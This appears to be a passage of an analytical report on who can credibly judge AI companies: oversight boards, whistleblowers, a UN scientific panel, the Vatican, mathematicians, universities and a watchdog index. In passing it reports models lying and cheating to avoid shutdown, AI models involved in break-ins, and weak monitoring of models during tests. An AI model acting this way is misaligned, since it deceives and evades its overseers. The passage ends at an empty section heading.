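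Meta's Oversight Board says the company has carried out or made progress on roughly three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. That figure includes work still under way, and a small change in wording counts as much as a major change of policy. A board can also get its way on most details and still have no say in the company's biggest decision of the year. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the US and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the board, which later criticised the company for acting hastily.

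The Oversight Board's access to information has depended on Meta's candour. When the board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, the company declined to answer seven of its 46 questions. Later that year the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. The board learned this after the Wall Street Journal published documents leaked by an employee, Frances Haugen.

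Meta's Oversight Board judges posts, so it can't tell the public whether Meta trains or tests its AI models responsibly. Its design would still improve on OpenAI's in one respect, because the board publishes its reasons and Meta's answers to its recommendations, so the public can see which ones Meta has refused.

### Employees as witnesses

Haugen could do what the Oversight Board couldn't because she had copies of the documents. An employee with a log or an email can establish a fact even if nobody trusts their motives.

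A general warning is harder to use. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there, and 100 million people saw his posts about the power of the technology, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that the speaker of New York's city council then asked him to testify. Giving up a well-paid job suggests that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about whether people will lose control of AI. His years at Anthropic make him a better witness to the company's conduct than to the future of AI.

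Employees' interests can bias them for or against their company. Those with shares gain if it does well, while a departing employee may have a grievance or a new employer. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it, threatening to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after it became public. Current and former staff then published an open letter asking AI companies for stronger protection from retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). That July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024).

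Staff can also be right about a problem and still not get it fixed. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports this from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who relied on the New York Times. According to the letter, the executives' answer was that slowing the tests down would have put the release schedule at risk. When Greg Casar, the Democrats' leader on the issue, wrote to OpenAI in August, the company's reply didn't mention the warnings.

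### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. It also denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

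Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said her offence was opening an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported the mistake within minutes. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three addressed the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. They wrote that they didn't believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their job mandates, and that the rules for the investigation were being written as it went along.

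A different explanation emerged later that month. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt used disappearing messages. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had investigated the break-in alongside METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs. OpenAI had some reason to worry, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

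A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many privacy-minded people in the field use them too, so they are weak evidence on their own. If the messages did disappear, nobody can now check what they contained. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because Korbak could have followed the norms of a chaotic investigation and still shared something forbidden under a later reading of the rules. OpenAI holds most of the remaining evidence, and until the company shows some of it to a neutral party, outsiders have no good basis for calling the three either leakers or martyrs.

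Dismissing safety staff can deter their colleagues from reporting dangers, even if the company was right to dismiss them. Suppose 20 employees notice a danger and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will report it is 88%. If the dismissals frighten them and each employee's chance falls to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%. A company with a good reason for dismissing safety staff therefore needs to explain it clearly, at least to the people who remain.

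The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, pointed out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed the White House Accord, which includes a promise to work with outside evaluators. The three writers have worked in a frontier lab or help AI whistleblowers, so they were likely to side with the researchers, but their dates are correct. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors could see. OpenAI hasn't ended that work, as METR is among the embedded assessors it announced in November. The second fear looks better founded, given how tightly OpenAI controls whom Apollo's team may talk to.

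### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a danger or a breach of the act, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their directors on it every quarter.

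SB 53 lets the employees it covers report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include METR, Redwood Research, journalists or the public, so the act would not have protected Korbak even if everything he told METR concerned a catastrophic danger. It also leaves out contractors and most engineers outside safety work, and it doesn't cover serious harms below the catastrophic threshold. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking to officials or superiors, and reckless AI development may be legal.

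Federal securities law fills some of the gaps by protecting employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. An Anthropic engineer who believed the company had misled investors about its safeguards would therefore be better protected once it listed its shares. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, extend to contractors. They also protect people who disclose information publicly in some cases, for example when officials have failed to act on a report in time.

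Adding accredited evaluators to SB 53's list while they are working on an assessment would protect staff who speak candidly to them. This change would be narrower than protecting every disclosure to every outsider, which would help spies and competitors. The company has already agreed to let the evaluators see confidential material, so its secrets would face little extra risk, and staff would no longer have to guess whether they could lose their jobs for being candid.

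### When an inside judge is worth having

The White House Accord makes a committee of each company's board the final safeguard, so the quality of these committees now matters at all six signatories. The existence of an independent committee tells the public little, because outsiders can't see whether it questioned every release or approved them all with little scrutiny.

An internal body is useful when it reaches a verdict the company didn't want, or produces evidence that someone else can check. Kolter's two delays meet the first test. He also described them under oath, which made his account more credible than a press release. Transluce's unredacted findings will give his committee evidence that OpenAI's managers didn't prepare. If the committee acts on them and explains why, outsiders can compare its reasons with what Transluce publishes.

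Most of the repairs are cheap. The committee could hire a few technical staff from a budget the company can't cut, and publish each year how many models it reviewed, how many it delayed, and how many it approved over staff objections. It could also answer the three researchers who asked it to protect the people who bring it bad news, since it depends on those people more than anyone else does.

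## Can a United Nations panel of scientists judge AI companies?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that answers to no company, can study the whole industry, but only from the outside, without the close knowledge that directors and staff have of their own company.

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), tasks the panel with synthesising and analysing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel must produce one report a year and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies and others. The report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The resolution excludes military uses of AI, so the panel probably couldn't examine Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

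An open call for members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

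The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Between reports it can issue thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. The first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, came out in September as an "advance unedited version". The panel is most likely to discuss a particular company's conduct in these briefs, which go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

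### Scientists, governments and the climate panel

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the panel's main dilemma in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Scientists lose credibility if governments interfere with their findings, but governments may ignore findings they had no part in. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by giving governments formal roles at the start and end of its work, while the AI panel gives them a much smaller role.

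| | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The panel, within the General Assembly's broad mandate | Governments help define them |
| Who approves the text | The panel's members | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line |
| How long a cycle takes | One year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years |
| Who sees members' declarations of interest | The UN | A standing committee, in confidence |

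The IPCC's method is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence will struggle to disown it later. In 2021, governments approved a summary that called human influence on the warming climate "unequivocal". If an AI assessment had begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and followed the IPCC's timetable, it would be ready in late 2028 at the earliest.

The IPCC's governments approve its summaries by consensus, so one government can hold out for softer wording. If the AI panel followed the same rule, the US and China could each block unwelcome sentences about their own developers, which would be a worse problem than delay for a panel judging AI companies. The UN says the AI panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval.

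Governments would probably ask different questions too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that, around the July dialogue in Geneva, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Capacity-building is a reasonable priority for countries with little computing power, but a panel that adopted it would spend less time on how companies behave.

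This freedom has weakened acceptance of the panel. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more in nominating experts, but richer countries refused. The US then still objected to the panel. Its delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported, and said that the US would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Of the 40 members, two are Chinese, one is Russian, and three are American or Canadian, so the fear of authoritarian control looks exaggerated. But most frontier developers are American, so the US government is best placed to act on the panel's findings, and it does not accept the panel's authority.

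Governments also keep one blunt form of control over the panel, because the General Assembly can decide whether to continue its mandate during a review that starts in 2027. The Assembly can't edit what the panel writes, but panel members who want the mandate renewed have some reason to avoid offending too many states.

### Employers and donors

Guterres called the panel "fully independent" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Yet four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce), according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. The Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated.

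Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, while Microsoft is its biggest investor, so their employees might favor different findings about OpenAI. The companies have much more in common on the question of whether voluntary safeguards work. Four members out of 40 can't outvote the rest, but the panel's report represents a "broad consensus". The panel has not explained how much agreement that requires, so a few persistent members might be able to soften a sentence.

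The European Union (2025) set a stricter rule for its own scientific panel on AI, whose experts should be independent of every provider of AI systems. Applied to the UN panel, that rule would disqualify at least five members and exclude people who know how these companies work. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a compromise in which industry would have a separate advisory council and any working group would include at most three experts with industry ties. This would have kept most of the expertise while making it clearer whose interests each person represented.

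Panel members can have ties to AI companies without working for one. In September 2026, the British outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*).

One such tie was public before the panel existed. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer AI. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The donations may give Bengio a reason to keep the donors' goodwill, though they give him no shares in either company. Because both donors worry about AI catastrophes, wanting their goodwill could make him harsher on the companies as easily as more lenient. His own public warnings about AI probably influence his judgment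 more than the money does.

The UN's acknowledgement of conflicts is less damning than the headline suggests, because its rules don't forbid them. The founding resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members to keep doing so once appointed. A member who declared a tie to a donor would have obeyed the rule. But the resolution has a weakness: it doesn't require anyone to publish the declarations. In July, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the panel's preliminary report contained none. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

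In the preliminary report, the members defend themselves by saying that they serve in a personal capacity and have each promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That would matter if Google told its employee what to write, but it does little about unconscious bias of the kind the forensic experts showed.

The panel's funding raises a similar question. The resolution directed the UN to support the panel "within existing resources", at a time when the UN was short of money, and invited donations from states, companies and foundations. The preliminary report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by technology wealth, but doesn't give the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues don't regard this as evidence of capture, but they want the panel to publish the details, pool its donations so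 that no donor pays for a particular piece of work, and set up a committee that can make members with conflicts of interest step aside.

These critics have ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear at the end of the article, and the panel could easily disclose its members' ties in the same way.

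### Does the panel's definition hide the developers?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to how the panel describes AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The panel's preliminary report describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio calls this "the system from nowhere". He fears that countries without their own AI researchers will copy the panel's framing into policy and then find it hard to hold anyone responsible.

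He is right about the definition, but the omission probably matters less than he thinks. The EU's AI Act also leaves out "human-defined", yet the EU can fine developers because the act separately defines a "provider" and places duties on providers.

Elsewhere, the panel's preliminary report finds that the companies being evaluated do most of the safety testing themselves, and that without independent assessment the public must rely mainly on "developer goodwill". It adds that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", which produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. These passages openly criticise developers as a group, though they name no individual company.

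Salvaggio's complaint is stronger when applied to individual sentences. The report describes models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" without identifying who trained them, gave them a goal or designed the test. Adding those facts would make the finding more precise. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the panel's first brief. Still, policymakers need to know what models do as well as who built them. A developer can be fully responsible for behaviour it neither intended nor understands, and blaming the developer doesn't show whether the next model will behave the same way.

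Salvaggio treats the IPCC as a model because it says plainly that human activity causes global warming. But the IPCC mostly attributes warming to human emissions in general, not to individual oil companies. The AI panel already does something comparable when it blames harm on design decisions. To judge OpenAI or Google individually, it would have to go further than the IPCC usually does.

### Judging without inspectors

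The panel must synthesise existing research, which also limits what it can find. Tucker and colleagues note that it warns about developers' self-assessments but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* complains that the report's account of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model rests on two Anthropic documents and a post by a partner in Anthropic's own programme. The report's reference list confirms that the first two are Anthropic's. Some of the evidence is less close to the companies. One of Tucker and colleagues' examples, the estimate of how quickly AI agents are learning to complete longer tasks, comes from METR rather than a developer.

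The panel has no inspectors, no power of compulsion and no mandate to punish anyone, so it can't obtain logs that a company keeps secret. The UN states in its FAQ that the panel is "not a regulatory body". The panel can consult outside experts informally, but a company that refused to answer its questions would risk only criticism in the panel's report. The panel therefore has to wait for evaluators, courts, whistleblowers or journalists to establish the facts about a company's conduct.

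The panel can still help governments decide which of those facts to believe. The preliminary report notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A health or finance ministry in such a country can't easily tell whether METR's criticism of Anthropic is sound. The panel's forty experts come from every region and are able to assess that criticism, and most have no obvious stake in the answer.

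*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) also reviews the evidence on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. Bengio led more than 100 experts in the review. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the report series. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. The UN panel covers more subjects, such as children's rights and neglected languages, and its mandate comes from the whole General Assembly, which gives it a broader claim to legitimacy.

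When the UN panel and the safety report agree, however, readers shouldn't count that as two independent judgments, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the panel cites the report for its warning about relying on developers' goodwill.

Some people want an international body with much stronger powers. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) reported in September that Stan Karanasios, a professor of information systems at the University of Queensland, had proposed a body modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a body could lead to mandatory third-party audits of AI models. The article links his proposal to the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, but the letter did not call for a global agency, so its signatures are weak evidence of how much experts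 would support one.

Both of Karanasios's models work mainly through governments. ICAO audits how well countries oversee aviation, and the nuclear agency inspects sites under agreements with states. A similar AI agency might first check whether the US government supervises OpenAI properly, before examining OpenAI itself. Even that would be useful while the American testing centre publishes nothing, but it would need the consent of the US government, which has just refused to accept a panel with no powers. Other countries could start without the US by sharing inspectors and making market access depend on inspection. The EU can already restrict a model's sale, and few frontier developers would want to lose several large markets at once.

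## What weight do churches, universities, watchdogs and the press carry?

Churches, universities, campaign groups and newspapers mostly appoint themselves as judges of AI companies, whereas the UN panel has a mandate from governments. They can't demand documents or impose fines, and they seldom see inside a company unless somebody leaks information. They have to persuade people, so their judgments carry only as much weight as the evidence and reasoning behind them.

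### The Pope's encyclical

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a formal letter setting out Catholic teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* is about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. Leo calls for discernment about AI and observes that even the people who train the systems do not fully understand them. OSV News, a Catholic news agency, saw stark differences between what he asks and how the industry works.

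The Vatican had already taken positions on regulation and corporate power. Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty on AI in his World Day of Peace message for 2024. In January 2025 two Vatican departments wrote in *Antiqua et Nova* that it is ethically troubling for a few powerful companies to control most of the main AI applications.

Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies what happens inside its models, spoke at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He listed the need to stay commercially viable, the race to stay at the research frontier, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He said the industry needs critics who are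 free of these pressures, because even sincere people inside it feel them.

Anthropic risked little by this admission. Olah gave no example of a decision in which commercial pressure had won, and a company can gain a reputation for honesty by confessing in general terms. He asked the Church for help with three questions: how to share AI's gains with the global poor, what human flourishing should look like, and what AI models are. Answering these questions doesn't require judging any decision Anthropic has made. But he also asked for informed critics who will tell the labs when they are failing, and those critics would have to judge the companies' decisions.

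The case for a judge outside the market is strongest on issues that are risky for companies to raise. A developer that proposed giving much of its profit to countries without an AI industry could lose investors and staff to a rival that kept quiet. Developers that agreed to slow down together could face an antitrust suit, like the one already filed against Anthropic and three others. The Pope faces neither risk, and the Church has about 1.4 billion members, many of them in poor countries that provide little of frontier developers' revenue.

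The Church can't test a model or read a monitoring log. The Pope needs no technical evidence to say that a company should not treat workers as disposable. But if he condemned a particular release as reckless, his verdict would be only as reliable as the evaluator or journalist who informed him.

The Church's record also weakens its claim to lecture others on accountability. In 2002 the Boston Globe showed that church leaders had moved abusive priests from parish to parish. In 2021 an independent commission requested by the French bishops estimated that clergy had abused about 216,000 minors in France since 1950. But this history supports Olah's argument. Leaders who believed in the Church's mission hid evidence to protect it, and reporters, prosecutors and outside investigators had to bring much of that evidence out.

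Catholic teaching has no authority over people of other faiths or none, but they may reach the same conclusions for their own reasons. Leaders from Judaism, Islam and several other religions have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that the Vatican launched in 2020, as have Microsoft and IBM. The agreement is broad partly because the principles are general.

Disagreement is more likely over what AI models are. Olah said his team finds internal states in models that function like joy or fear, and that he doesn't know what this means. *Antiqua et Nova* describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not a form of it, and draws partly on a theological account of the person. An atheist has no reason to accept that account, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that Olah left evangelical Christianity for atheism.

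*Why the Vatican Invited Anthropic to the Pope's AI Encyclical Presentation* overstates the event's novelty when it calls it a sign of an "unprecedented alliance" between the Church and Silicon Valley, since Microsoft and IBM were involved earlier. Leo publicly thanked Olah, according to Aleteia (2026), and Olah spoke of "a long collaboration". Sharing a platform with the Church gave Anthropic some moral prestige, and Vatican officials who value the relationship may hesitate to criticise the company later.

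On the other hand, an insider confirmed in front of the cardinals that the incentives are a real problem, which makes the Pope's concern harder to dismiss as ignorance of business. Judging by the gap that OSV News saw, the invitation also probably didn't soften the encyclical. The greater worry is how the invitation will affect later statements. The Vatican could reduce that risk by giving the same platform to Anthropic's rivals and critics, and by naming Anthropic when it criticises something the company has done.

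### Twenty-five Fields medallists

Mathematicians can see firsthand what AI companies are doing to mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains the full text.

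The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems. They object that companies use these problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians use them to gain understanding. They write that companies often announce solutions too hastily to write them up properly or cite earlier work. They fear that a flood of answers will disrupt the way mathematicians develop ideas and pass them on to students.

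These claims deserve different amounts of trust. Few people are better placed than a Fields medallist to judge whether a proof in their own area gives proper credit. Their warning that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground" predicts something that has never happened before, so their track record helps much less. The purpose of mathematics is a question of values, and a medal doesn't give anyone the final word on it. The declaration also doesn't name a company or document a particular case, so no company has to answer it.

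The medallists have a stake in the outcome, because they won their status partly by solving problems that very few people could solve, and AI makes that ability less rare. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that AI disrupts a system that gives prizes and prestige to whoever solves a hard problem first. He compares this to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge and now done by GPS. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans makes a similar comparison to the lost habit of browsing library shelves. Nguyen's view also calls for caution, because he works for one of the companies competing to develop AI.

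M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, makes an objection that is harder to attribute to commercial interest. He agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for producing papers. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to change that. He may be right, but the companies' race could still damage mathematics even if mathematicians' own incentives were already bad.

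Another Fields medallist, Gowers (2026), writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that some mathematicians, himself included, care more about solving problems and value understanding mainly as a way to do it. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of its Pro models, but has never paid him. He adds that his Cambridge group had been trying to teach computers to prove theorems as humans do, and that the success of language models removed one of the main motivations for that work. Because he discloses interests on both sides, readers can judge his dissent much more easily.

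Terence Tao's signature carries weight for a similar reason. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* reports that he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, so nobody can easily call him a lifelong opponent of the technology.

Tao regrets that the medallists had no time to consult more widely. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), released in June, grew from a workshop held the previous September and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It therefore has a better claim to represent the profession, though the medallists' text attracted more than 7,200 signatories within five days. Those signatures show acceptance, but they are weaker evidence that the medallists are right, because the text already carried the names of 25 of the most admired mathematicians when people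 signed it.

Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote an open letter to its president, Paul Nurse, about existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of the signatories has any significant involvement with AI companies. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry. Excluding people with industry ties made the group's independence easy to see, but it kept out one of the people who knew the most. The signatories are well placed to judge how quickly AI has improved at mathematics, but whether it threatens humanity also depends on how models behave and how well companies control them, which mathematicians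 don't see from their own work.

### Universities and their sponsors

Most of these mathematicians could do their work with very little from AI companies, but academics who study AI often need the companies' money, computers or models.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among the AI researchers whose funding they could determine, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The Abdallas did not measure whether the money changed anyone's findings, but the evidence from drug trials is a reason to suspect that it sometimes does.

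Universities' dependence on computing power may matter more than their dependence on grants. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Few universities can build anything comparable, so their researchers have to study a company's model on the company's terms. Public computing programmes help only partly. The US government's pilot for a national AI research resource, launched in 2024, relied on contributions from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

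Good rules can only partly protect the independence of academics who work with a company, as a study of the 2020 US election shows. Meta let outside researchers run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over their papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, concluded that the research was trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". In 2024 other researchers pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during one of the experiments, so the ordinary feed it tested was not the one users normally saw. The papers could therefore report their measurements accurately and still mislead readers about Meta's usual conduct.

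Tenure, which makes a professor very hard to dismiss, is the best-known safeguard. It lets a professor call a company reckless without risking a salary, but it can't replace a lost grant or restore access to a model. Only about a quarter of US faculty held full-time tenured posts in 2021, according to the American Association of University Professors. Doctoral students have no such protection, and a student who hopes to work at a company such as OpenAI has a reason not to publish work that criticizes it. Ahmed and his co-authors found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020.

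The misinformation researcher Joan Donovan alleged in 2023 that Harvard had shut down her project to protect its relationship with Meta, after a foundation run by Mark Zuckerberg and his wife pledged $500 million to the university. Harvard denied it and said the project had ended because it lacked a faculty leader. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but in either case Donovan was a staff member without tenure, and a tenured professor would have been much harder to remove.

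Universities still publish findings that their sponsors will dislike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about the large models behind AI products declined in 2025, after improving the year before, and that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on tests of responsible behaviour. An earlier edition listed Google and OpenAI among its supporters, which makes the criticism more convincing. The decline also makes it harder for other outsiders to judge these companies, because most of them rely on what the companies publish.

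### How a watchdog turns evidence into grades

The most prominent attempt to grade AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. It draws this evidence from public material and the companies' answers to a survey.

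Seven unpaid experts then give each company a letter grade in each domain, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C) and averages them.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
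| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

The letter grades are a coarse summary. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both received a C although their scores differ by more than a quarter of a point, while OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score was 0.02 too low. If all seven experts graded every domain and the domains count equally, each company's score is an average of 42 grades, and OpenAI would have kept its C+ if about three of its grades had been one step higher. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed or whether a C is the average of Bs and Ds.

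The panel's work is strongest where anyone can repeat it. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached certain danger thresholds. A reader can check this by comparing the old policies with the new ones. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, and the experts called the companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate", an opinion that is much harder to check.

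Public information mainly shows what a company says it does. For example, the experts thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They could see this because the dispute was public, and they might have given a higher rating to a company that silenced its critics more discreetly.

The survey fills some gaps, and more than half of the companies answered it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the experts can't compare the answers with internal records as METR could at Anthropic. The three leading companies all got their best grades for sharing information, so the ranking partly rewards openness, which is a virtue but is different from safety.

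The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not cover the Hugging Face break-in or the break-ins by Anthropic's models, both of which became public in July. Citing Anthropic's first place as a verdict on its conduct in those cases misuses the Index.

The institute calls the Index impartial but also says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and failing grades help its case. Some graders are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which lobbies for AI laws, and David Krueger, who founded the group Evitable, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous".

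The institute also has ties to the companies it grades. Its co-founders include Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, and Victoria Krakovna, who has worked at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, though his company xAI still received a failing grade. These ties don't show that anyone adjusted a grade, but an index that ranks Anthropic first should mention Tallinn's investment beside the ranking.

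A campaigning judge is likely to mark everyone down, so the order of the companies is probably more reliable than their grades. The institute's outlook should most affect scores in the existential safety domain. If the domains count equally, leaving that one out would not change the order, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart. Someone who thinks existential risk is a fantasy could therefore accept most of the ranking while rejecting Mistral's F.

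### How reporters establish facts

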